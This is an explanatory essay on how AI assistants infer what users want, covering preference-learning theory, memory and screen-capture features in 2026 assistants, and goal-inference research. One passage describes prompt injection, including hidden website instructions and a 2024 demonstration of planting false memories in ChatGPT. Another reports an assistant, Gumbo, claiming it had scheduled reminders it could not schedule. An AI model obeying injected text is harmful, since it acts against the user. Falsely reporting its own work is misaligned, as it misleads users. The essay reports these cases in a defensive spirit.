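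They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The system sees only the behaviour. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Even then, any reward function fits. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, namely one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Suppose a user always books steakhouses. All of these explanations predict exactly the same bookings:

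- They want steak and choose sensibly.
- They want nothing in particular and book steakhouses out of fixed habit.
- They find each booking rewarding in itself, whatever dinner is like, and do whatever is most rewarding at that moment.
- They hate steakhouses and always choose what they like least.

Preferring the simplest explanation is a natural response, and scientists do it when several theories fit the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue against relying on it here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Their argument has four steps.

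1. Running any correct explanation produces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.
2. An explanation such as "fixed habit, no goals" consists of that description plus a few lines of code.
3. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest ones available.
4. If you take the true explanation and reverse both the goal and the planner, you get one of almost the same length that predicts the same behaviour and has the opposite goal.

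These steps hold for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer than the absurd ones, though they argue for this without proving it. A sensible explanation of a person has to include precise details about their biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The fourth step doesn't depend on this claim about length, because even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short.

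The practical consequences could be severe. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under at least one of them.

Despite this result, we routinely judge what others want and where they went wrong, and our judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. A language model trained on human writing probably absorbs many of these assumptions, since people often write about each other's aims and mistakes. It would also absorb our disagreements.

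Asking the user doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. An answer such as "I booked that by mistake" is also behaviour, and it helps only if the assistant assumes that people usually tell the truth about such things. That assumption is reasonable, but the assistant can't derive it from behaviour alone.

### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

One reply is to assume a little about people and learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long such tasks take will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that attributes the delay to a preference for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys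 writing through the night.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn these biases from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want would also satisfy that assumption. So they also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the system already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the second case, the system can learn the person's biases from the known tasks and use them to infer goals in the others.

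Shah and colleagues tested learning people's biases on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But to learn them, the system had to replace an exact planning calculation with a neural network that approximated it, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases. The problem was partly the limitations of planning networks in 2019, so better networks might make learning biases more worthwhile, but systems would still need some assumptions.

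If a system knows about a person's bias, the bias can even help it infer their goal. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards they wanted, so their behaviour wouldn't show which they preferred. An optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which does show their preference. However, the usual models of behaviour were still wrong in most applications, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That paper also cites experiments in which more accurate models led to smaller errors.

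Another reply is to combine several kinds of signal. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at first and that comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. They add that a person's choice of signal is itself evidence. If a user switches the assistant off when they could have corrected it, the assistant's plan was probably too flawed to correct.

An assistant can catch errors by comparing different signals. If the user always books steakhouses but has written "I don't eat meat", the assistant has reason to suspect that the bookings were for someone else. The assistant still has to make an assumption about how each signal relates to the goal, so this doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. But the assumptions can fail separately, so an assistant that relies on several is more likely to notice when one is wrong.

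### Applying the models to language-model assistants

These models were hard to use outside toy problems, partly because someone had to list the possible goals in advance. A language model can propose those goals in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) uses this ability to adapt the cooperative game to conversations. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model suggest several possible intents, such as "a quiet vegetarian restaurant" or "the best steak in town", then weights them and revises both the list and the weights as the user speaks. It also treats corrections as evidence, so if the user rejects a suggested steakhouse, REVOIR lowers the weight of the intents that would have led them to accept it.

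REVOIR uses these beliefs to decide whether to act or ask a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ADAPT, a set of household planning tasks in which users have unstated preferences. Without extra training, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. But the users were simulated by a language model that was given a set of preferences, so the test doesn't cover people who are undecided or answer carelessly.

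Bayes' rule needs the probability that a user with a given intent would have said what they said. Language models can calculate such probabilities, but the results often change with irrelevant features such as typos and text length. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore also depart from the formula by having a language model judge how consistent each intent is with the conversation. This may matter because a consistency score might not account for what else the user could have said, as the denominator in the formula of Jeon and colleagues does. For example, "somewhere to eat" is consistent with wanting any restaurant and with wanting a vegetarian one, so a judge that checks only for consistency would score both intents equally, even if a user who needed vegetarian food would usually have said so.

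Other researchers have a model infer goals from actions alone. In one task from *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone trying to put two coloured blocks together in a grid world. The helper has to come up with the person's possible goals on its own and update them at every step. If it waits until it is certain, there is little left to help with, but if it commits too early, it may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course.

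## What do today's assistants draw on besides the prompt?

The software behind today's AI assistants mostly gives the model more text along with the request, and the model has to work out what that text implies about the user. For the dinner request, the extra text might be a saved note about the guest's diet, a month of emails, or last week's complaint about a noisy restaurant. The companies that sell these assistants describe nothing like the calculation of probabilities over reward functions.

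### How the extra text reaches the model

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. For each request, the software around it assembles a single long input, called the *context*, and the model answers from this context and what it learned in training. Anything the assistant seems to remember about a user is text that the software stored elsewhere and added to the context.

| Signal | Who writes it | How it reaches the model |
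|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that offers the assistant | The software includes it in every conversation |
| Custom instructions | The user, once, in the settings | The software includes them in every conversation |
| Project file, such as AGENTS.md | The user or colleagues, sometimes with a model's help | A coding agent loads it when working on that project |
| Memory | Usually a model, from past conversations | The software adds selected entries, or the model looks them up |
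| Mail, calendars and other accounts | The user and everyone who writes to them | The model runs a search and the software adds the results |
| Screen content | Whoever made what is on the screen | As an image, or as a summary that a model wrote earlier |

Programmers keep a plain text file called AGENTS.md with their code. They use it to tell coding agents, which are models that write and run software, how to test the project and which conventions to follow.

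Standing instructions are already in the model's context, whereas the model has to search for an email. Suppose the guest mentioned being vegetarian in a message last spring. An assistant with access to the user's mail could find that message, but only if it checked for dietary restrictions, and a user who has forgotten about them won't ask it to. A line in the custom instructions ("my partner is vegetarian") works even when the user wouldn't have mentioned the diet and the assistant wouldn't have searched for it.

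Products increasingly combine these signals. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists what a company's agent can draw on: instructions, attached files, memory, connected apps, the surrounding Slack conversation, and its own earlier output. A schedule or trigger can also start the agent, so there may be no new message from the user.

Anthropic's assistant Claude used to keep its memory of a user as a daily summary of their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), separate entries replaced the summary in July, and Claude reads and updates them during a conversation. Since August, users have been able to edit or delete each entry. Claude leaves topics such as health and beliefs out of memory unless the user chooses to include them. This protects people, but it might also keep Claude from remembering that a guest avoids meat for religious reasons. Anthropic also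 notes that memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for organisations.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, creates memories from past conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, to avoid summarising unfinished work, then removes passwords and other secrets and writes what seems useful into files on the user's computer. Because a model chooses what to keep, any given detail may not be saved. OpenAI advises teams to put rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md instead.

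Assistants can also connect to more kinds of accounts than before. During 2026, Anthropic let Claude read health and fitness data (January), send email through Microsoft 365 (July) and view linked bank accounts (November), though not on every plan or in every country.

### From the screen to the context: Chronicle

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Chronicle, a feature that builds Codex's memories from what is on the user's screen, so that people don't have to describe what they have been working on. For example, a programmer might type "fix the error I was just looking at" without identifying the error, which was on the screen a few minutes earlier. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes the process from start to finish.

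1. The user turns on Memories and then Chronicle, and gives Codex permission to record the screen and use the Mac's accessibility functions.
2. Chronicle saves captures of the screen in a temporary folder. While it is running, it deletes any that are more than six hours old.
3. From time to time it starts a short Codex session in the background. The session may receive selected captures, text extracted from them, the times involved and the locations of files. This processing takes place on OpenAI's servers.
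4. The session summarises the recent activity, and Chronicle stores the summary as text files on the user's computer.
5. When the user later gives Codex a task, the software may add relevant parts of those files to the context.
6. If the memory points to a better source, such as a document or a Slack thread, Codex opens that source and works from it directly.

The last step makes up for some of what the summary loses. Unlike the shortening in Mguni and colleagues' model, this summarising happens before the user has asked for anything, so the background session has to guess what will matter later. The summary may well leave out a message about Friday's guest that was on the screen for ten seconds in the middle of two hours of code. If it mentioned the message but not the guest's diet, Codex could still use it to work out where to look.

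OpenAI released Chronicle as an optional research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Macs outside the EU, the UK and Switzerland. It doesn't record sound. OpenAI says it doesn't train on the captures, or keep them on its servers after processing unless the law requires it. But once Codex uses the summaries in a later session, OpenAI may use that content to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

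OpenAI lists three drawbacks of Chronicle before telling users how to turn it on. The background sessions quickly use up a subscriber's allowance, the stored memories are unencrypted, and malicious instructions on a web page the user visits may steer Codex. Users can pause Chronicle before opening something sensitive, and can edit or delete the memory files, although OpenAI tells them not to add information by hand. It also asks them not to record meetings without the other participants' consent.

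OpenAI's documentation still listed all these limits at the end of May 2026. It gives no figures for how often the summaries are right or how much typing they save. OpenAI has since made a different product available in the countries excluded from Chronicle. That product relies mainly on connected apps and its own computer.

### Assistants that start work by themselves

That product is dots, one of three *proactive assistants* released in autumn 2026. A proactive assistant acts or speaks without being prompted to. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Muse had more than 10 million users after about six weeks, with about a quarter active on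 any given day.

All three start with a good deal of information besides the prompt. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts from the user's ChatGPT memory and any apps they connect. Duet carries over the memory, connected apps and saved procedures the user already has in Claude, and Anthropic's *Claude Duet* advertises more than 6,000 possible connections and add-ons. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Muse can connect to email, calendars and health information. Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) adds Instagram, Facebook, and the user's car and home. Muse can also write its own connections to other services.

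Assistants differ more in what they do unasked. Duet sends a short briefing each morning and then watches the connected apps, messaging the user only when something needs attention, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). Shao explains that Duet checks the apps every few hours because constant checks would quickly use up the subscriber's allowance. If the guest emailed on Friday afternoon to say they had stopped eating gluten, Duet might not see the email before dinner.

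OpenAI's examples for dots involve more initiative. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the shop will match the price, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nobody asked it to watch the price. The dot inferred that the user wants to pay less, which is a public detail because nearly everyone shares that goal. Asking for approval lets the few people who don't want the bother decline. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) is vaguer, promising that Muse will proactively help with people's goals and suggest ideas. Meta also says Muse learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user.

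All three companies promise that the user stays in control, but they draw the line in different places.

- **Duet.** Anthropic's product page shows a café owner approving a $640 permit fee, and Duet asking before it sends an email to an investor. In the same example, Duet asks the county for an inspection date and reports it afterwards, with no separate approval shown. A classifier, which is a model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and not allowed, also checks that Duet isn't taking steps the user didn't ask for.
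- **Dots.** The user decides what a dot may do alone, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval, as Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports.
- **Muse.** It proposes a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, according to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. Everything it sends to the outside world passes through a separate program, Sentinel, which Muse can't override.

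An approval can cover more than the user had in mind. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Once the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A user who approves a sign-in so that a dot can book a table for Friday has that booking in mind, so the approval is weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere, as with Alice's reward function.

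Claude Tag raises a different difficulty because it works for a whole team. Anthropic introduced it in June 2026 as a version of Claude that joins a company's channels in Slack, a workplace messaging service. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "ambient" mode that keeps employees up to date without being asked and follows up on tasks they seem to have forgotten. Claude Tag also builds a memory from a channel's conversation, according to Quartz (2026). Colleagues may want different things from the same thread, and one of them may have dropped a task on purpose.

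How well any of these assistants choose their moment to speak is a separate problem from what they read.

### How developers tell models to read intent

Developers also write general guidance on how literally to take a request and use it in training, because more context doesn't settle that question. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own affairs and to care about their long-term well-being. In Gabriel's terms, the constitution starts from intentions and also gives some weight to interests.

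In the dinner example, the immediate request is a table for two on Friday. The deeper goal is a pleasant evening with the guest, and one unstated standard is that both people can eat at the restaurant. An assistant interprets the request too literally if it books the steakhouse, and too liberally if it decides the user would be happier cooking at home and orders groceries.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which the company revised in October 2026. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes the main change as asking models to understand the purpose of an instruction before applying it. In one example, a user who has mentioned in another conversation that she is pregnant asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should write the message and leave out the pregnancy. The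 pregnancy may well be the reason for the change, so a model that used everything it had to produce the most convincing message would wrongly include it.

Both documents also rank the parties whose instructions a model should follow. For Claude, the order is Anthropic, which sets the outer limits, then *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, and then users. Claude should normally follow an operator's instruction without being told the reason, as a new employee would, but operators may not turn it against the users it is serving. The Model Spec similarly ranks OpenAI first, then developers, then users. A booking site could therefore tell its assistant to discuss only restaurants, and a user couldn't override that, but the site couldn't have the assistant lie about the cancellation fee.

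Instructions from anyone else carry no authority. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and decide what to do based on what the user wants. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec apply the same rule to quoted text, web pages and tool outputs. To follow this rule, a model has to keep track of who wrote which part of its context, because it receives all of these together as text.

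### Do standing instructions help?

The best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can check results by running tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared how several coding agents did on the same tasks with and without an instruction file. Some tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real problems in popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so the researchers had models write them as the agents' developers recommend. The researchers also collected 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose programmers had written their own instruction files.

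Files written by programmers raised the success rate by about 4% on average, while files written by models lowered it by about 3%. Both kinds raised the cost of the work by more than 20%, because the agents read more of the project and ran more tests. The model-written files mostly repeated the project's existing documentation, and they did help once the researchers deleted that documentation. The formula for side information would lead us to expect this when a file duplicates other input.

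Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result when they ran an agent on 124 changes from 10 projects. With an AGENTS.md file, the agent's median running time was 29% lower and it wrote 17% less text. The two studies used different projects and measured efficiency differently, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Neither study is a good test of whether the files convey what programmers want. A task counts as solved if the code passes tests that check whether the software works. Those tests generally don't check whether the agent used the tools the team prefers, which is the sort of private detail people put in these files. Gloaguen and colleagues report more direct evidence on this. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't, so they did follow the instructions. Whether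 that was worth the extra cost depends on how much the team cares about uv, which the success rate doesn't measure.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping such files to a minimum, and Yang and colleagues' results on long prompts suggest the same. By that reasoning, custom instructions would include "my partner is vegetarian" but leave out "please be accurate", since accuracy is already a default goal.

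### Does memory help?

A model may not use a preference even when it is in the context. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later question to which it was relevant. They put unrelated conversation between the two and tested ten models. After ten turns, about 3,000 tokens, most of the models followed the preference in fewer than 10% of their answers unless the prompt reminded them to. In Kwon's experiments, models similarly failed to act on an intent that a probe could read from their internal state.

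Preferences also change. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark of more than 180 simulated users whose tastes and circumstances develop over as many as 60 conversations. Models had to pick the reply that best suited the user at that moment, and the leading models of early 2025 were right about half the time. They were better at recalling a fact about the user than at applying it to a new situation, as an assistant usually must when booking a dinner.

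A follow-up, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), focused on preferences that users reveal without stating. Leading models scored between 37% and 48%. A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained to keep a running memory of about 2,000 tokens, scored 55% while reading a sixteenth of the text it would have read with the full history. A good summary can therefore be more useful than the conversations it came from, presumably because the model has less to search through. But this model was trained for the task, so its score is little evidence about summaries in general.

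The models in these studies are one or two generations old, and newer ones probably do better at picking out a preference from a long conversation. The studies also used artificial users. Researchers knew the right answer because they had written the preferences themselves, so the benchmarks can't show how often a real person's remembered preferences are relevant to their next request.

### When extra context makes things worse

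A memory can be out of date. The guest may have been vegetarian in March and started eating fish in August, and the assistant has no reason to doubt its note unless somebody mentions the change. That error only narrows the menu slightly, but a guest wrongly recorded as eating everything may get no dinner. An assistant could allow for this by trusting an old note of a dietary restriction more than an old note that the guest has none. Separate, editable entries like Claude's also make an outdated fact easier to find and delete than a sentence in a summary, if the user checks them.

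An assistant can misuse an accurate memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested this with about 1,700 cases drawn from long conversations, and sorted the failures into bringing up irrelevant facts, repeating the same ones, and using them to flatter the user. Adding a memory system made these failures common across the models tested, which tended to use whatever they had retrieved even when the question didn't call for it. For example, a user who once mentioned training for a marathon may not want every restaurant recommendation based on it. Listeners also expect what is said to be relevant (Grice's maxim of relation), so an assistant that brings up the marathon implies that it matters to the answer.

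Mistaking someone else's words for the user's wishes is more dangerous. It can happen innocently, as when a colleague's email in the same thread asks for "somewhere with a proper steak". It can also result from *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a line on a restaurant's website telling AI assistants to book the £150 tasting menu. Every added source of context gives strangers another place to put such instructions, and a proactive assistant may read them when the user isn't there.

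Memory can make such an attack last. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document or web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, including that the user was 102 years old. ChatGPT then treated them as facts about the user in later conversations. Codex has a setting that addresses this risk. OpenAI says it prevents Codex from forming memories from any conversation that used web searches or outside tools. But Codex then learns nothing from those conversations, which may be the ones it could learn the most from.

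No company claims to have solved the problem. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that it may already be under attack, and Sheasha writes that it "can and will still make mistakes". Muse never sees the user's real passwords, and Meta pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections for dots reduce the risk from hidden instructions but don't remove it. These measures mostly limit the damage after a model has followed a malicious instruction, and they don't help the model tell whose wishes it is reading.

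Finally, an assistant that has private information can disclose it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this using invented users with more than 100 personal facts each. A given fact was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others, like the pregnancy in OpenAI's example. The worst of the leading models disclosed up to 69% of the facts it should have withheld. Models that disclosed less tended to leave out information the task needed. For GPT-5, the share of facts wrongly disclosed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, so a test of a single conversation would greatly underestimate how much a model discloses over months of use.

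Developers have started to add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic describes a classifier in Duet that checks each message for sensitive information, and administrators can restrict what Claude Tag remembers and uses in each Slack channel. These controls protect the user or their employer. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the question of what happens to the data of the user's family as well. When a user connects their inbox so that the assistant can learn about Friday's guest, they also share the guest's emails without asking the guest.

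## How well can a system infer goals by watching a person work?

An assistant that can see the user's screen has much more information than the six words of the dinner request. On Friday morning, it might see the user read a message from the guest, open three restaurant websites and close one after glancing at the menu. It still has to infer the user's goal from these actions. Researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and Microsoft began selling a partial solution in 1997.

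### Lumière: clues in a spreadsheet

Microsoft began the Lumière project in 1993 to work out when Excel users needed help, and with what. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe first testing whether human experts could do this. The experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice without knowing the user's tasks. The users thought an experimental help system was advising them.

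The experts could recognise users' goals, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. When they guessed wrong and gave bad advice, users still took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed right and gave more advice along the same lines.

These sessions gave the researchers a list of useful clues.

| Clue | What the user does |
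|---|---|
| Search | Opens several menus, scrolls through text, or clicks on parts of the screen that do nothing |
| Focus of attention | Selects or lingers on one object or passage |
| Introspection | Pauses suddenly after a spell of activity, or slows down a lot |
| Undesired effects | Undoes an action, or closes a dialog box without using it |
| Inefficient commands | Takes a long route when there is a shortcut |
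| Content | Works with features specific to the task or document |

Any of these clues can appear when the user doesn't need help. Someone who pauses may be stuck or on the phone. Lumière weighed the clues with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what, with probabilities attached. In one part of the network, expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user needs help. Needing help makes a pause and a search through the menus more likely, and distraction also makes a pause more likely. The system works backwards from the pause and the search to calculate the probability that the user would welcome help.

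Suppose a user needs help one time in five. They pause 60% of the time when they need help and 20% of the time when they don't. For searching the menus, the figures are 50% and 10%. A pause alone raises the probability that they need help from 0.20 to 0.43. A pause and a search together raise it to:

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

If the system also detects that the phone rang, it can infer very little from the pause, because a distracted user would have paused anyway. The search alone gives a probability of 0.56.

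In the real network, experts supplied the probabilities. They also specified how quickly each clue should lose weight, so that an old menu search counted less than a recent one. The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and could combine the user's actions with any words they typed into a help query. It offered help without being asked when the probability passed a threshold that users could adjust. In one demonstration, it did so after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

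Lumière led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, the animated character many people remember as a paperclip. The product covered far more goals than the prototype but left out much of the research. It kept no lasting profile of the user, took no account of their skill, and considered only their most recent actions. If the user typed a question, it ignored those actions too. It also dropped the calculation of whether the user wanted help, and showed its inferences only on request. Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often either system was right.

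### General User Models: from screenshots to statements

Unlike Lumière, which could recognise only problems its designers had thought of, a *general user model* (GUM) has no predefined list of problems. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues had language models write statements about a person in ordinary English, each with a confidence score. For example, if a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the GUM might record that the user has an invitation to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0) and that they need to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4). Together the statements form a *user model*, a system's stored, revisable beliefs about a particular user.

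The GUM builds and updates these beliefs in five steps.

1. **Observe.** Software takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. A model that can read images transcribes them and describes what the user did.
2. **Audit.** A language model considers whether this user would expect the system to record the information, given what it already knows about them. It should block a banking password, for instance.
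3. **Propose.** The language model explains what the observation suggests about the user, writes a statement, and gives it a confidence score. It also estimates how soon the statement will go out of date.
4. **Retrieve.** The system searches for related statements it has already stored, favouring recent ones.
5. **Revise.** The language model compares the old and new statements, along with the evidence for each, and rewrites them with new confidence scores. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays on file, but searches no longer return it by default.

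In one of the paper's examples, the GUM had recorded, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then recorded that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and again assigned a confidence of 6. The revised statement was that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10, which is a big jump from two moderately confident statements. Lumière's confidence came from a calculation that anyone could check, but here the language model generates the number without one.

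Shaikh and colleagues tested the GUM on 18 people, most of them from a university. Each participant gave it their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements, plus ten from each of two simplified versions. Participants rated 76% of the full system's statements as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. The simplified versions scored 73% and 74%, so retrieval and revision did not significantly affect accuracy. But when participants compared statements side by side, they preferred the full system's.

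Retrieval brought the confidence scores closer to the truth. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. A system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18, so the full system's confidence scores, taken at face value, were barely more useful than a single constant, although the researchers call the system well calibrated. Most of the error came from too little confidence, so rescaling the scores might make them more informative.

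Some mistakes came from the emails themselves. One participant's GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests. Other GUMs gave too much weight to a hobby or a recent purchase. An assistant could similarly give too much weight to ten steakhouse receipts.

The researchers also built Gumbo, an assistant that creates a GUM from the user's screen and uses it to make suggestions. Five people ran it for five days, with no suggestions on the first day. They rated 79% of a sample of its statements as accurate. The Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a system would get by giving every statement a confidence of 50%.

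Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant moving across the country, it produced a plan that accounted for their roommate, budget and moving date, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. But about a fifth of all suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it couldn't do. It also tended to offer help with tasks the person was just finishing or had already done.

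### LongNAP: predicting the next two minutes

Researchers can check a prediction about what someone will do next by waiting, but to check a statement about that person they usually have to ask. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LongNAP to predict a person's next eight actions from their last 16.

The data came from an earlier project that recorded people's phone screens. The researchers selected 20 people who used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in March and April 2021. This gave them 1.9 million screenshots from about 1,800 hours of use. A model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds, so eight actions cover about two minutes.

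A month of someone's phone use is too much to put into the model's input all at once. Training on it isn't enough either, because an important detail, such as a new appointment, may appear only once. LongNAP therefore learns to search the person's history:

1. It reads the recent actions and writes a short note about what the person may be doing.
2. It uses the note to search a library of earlier notes and observations about the same person.
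3. It writes a fuller note that takes account of what it found, then predicts eight actions.
4. During training, another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the prediction with what the person did and scores the similarity from 0 to 1. Training makes high-scoring notes and predictions more likely, and the best note goes into the library.

Suppose a researcher has just read critical reviews of their paper. LongNAP might first write a note guessing that they will revise it. The library might then return notes showing that this person puts off writing, delegates work and prefers Slack. LongNAP would use these to predict that they will open Slack and divide the work among their coauthors.

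The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. They compared it with other ways of using the same underlying model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

| Method | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | Qwen | 0.38 |
| Prompt with recent actions and retrieved history | Gemini | 0.27 |
| Prompt with recent actions only | Gemini | 0.26 |
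| Ordinary training on the person's actions | Qwen | 0.21 |
| Prompt with recent actions and retrieved history | Qwen | 0.20 |
| Prompt with recent actions only | Qwen | 0.18 |

Written reasoning and retrieval both improved LongNAP's score. In a test on five of the people, it fell from 0.38 to 0.30 without the reasoning and to 0.32 without retrieval. Training on the individual seems to matter too. When the researchers trained a single LongNAP model on ten people and tested it on five others, it averaged about 0.26, only slightly better than Gemini's 0.23.

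Shaikh and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 or more as a good match, meaning that the predicted and real sequences share the same main activity but may differ in details or order. Of LongNAP's predictions for the next two minutes, 17.1% reached that score. In one pair that scored 0.6, both sequences had the person open a browser and look at charts on the same dashboard, then diverged. A prediction of music videos instead of the dashboard scored 0.

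When LongNAP made 20 attempts at each prediction, at least one was a good match 36.3% of the time, but an assistant wouldn't know which attempt to trust. Agreement between the attempts is a better guide to whether a prediction is reliable. In the tenth of cases where the attempts agreed most closely, 25.9% of single predictions were good matches.

The comparison may favour LongNAP because, unlike the models that were prompted or trained in the ordinary way, it was trained using the same judge that later scored it. Two of the researchers also compared predictions with the real actions by hand. LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons, and its closest rival, Gemini with retrieved history, won 58.5%. LongNAP's lead is therefore probably real, though the exact scores are less certain.

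The record of what people did is also imperfect, because a model wrote it. In a separate test on computer recordings, model-written descriptions scored 0.70 for similarity to human ones when the model had keyboard and mouse data, but 0.60 when it had only the images. The phone data contained only images, so some of LongNAP's apparent errors may be errors in the record.

LongNAP did best on people with fixed routines. For one person, who used their phone almost entirely for online surveys, LongNAP scored 0.46, while Gemini scored 0.42 with no training on that person. Similarly, *SERUM* (2026) describes a system that learned patterns of actions and intents from 61 first-person videos. Its predictions beat simple frequency counts by the most on structured tasks such as coding.

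An assistant that perfectly predicts what a user will do next could still be a bad assistant. If the user has forgotten that Friday's guest is vegetarian and is about to open a steakhouse's booking page, an assistant that acted on its prediction would book the wrong restaurant sooner. Shaikh and colleagues raise a similar worry about people who procrastinate, since a model trained to do what they would do next may help them procrastinate.

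### From actions to motives

Two other studies from 2026 try to infer people's motives. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a GUM misses many motives because it groups statements about similar things, while a single motive can lead to very different actions. For example, someone might switch between three note-taking apps, spend an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandon a half-written outline. Together, these actions suggest a person who enjoys setting up productivity systems more than using them.

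The method gathers a day's observations of a person and has a language model group the ones that conflict or form a pattern. An observation can belong to several groups, and the model writes an "insight" about the person's motives for each group. The method then combines the insights from different days in the same way.

Nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days. They then rated its insights and a GUM's statements from −3 to +3, giving 174 ratings in all.

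| Question | Insights | GUM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Does this reveal something important about who I am? | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is it accurate? | 1.30 | 1.72 |

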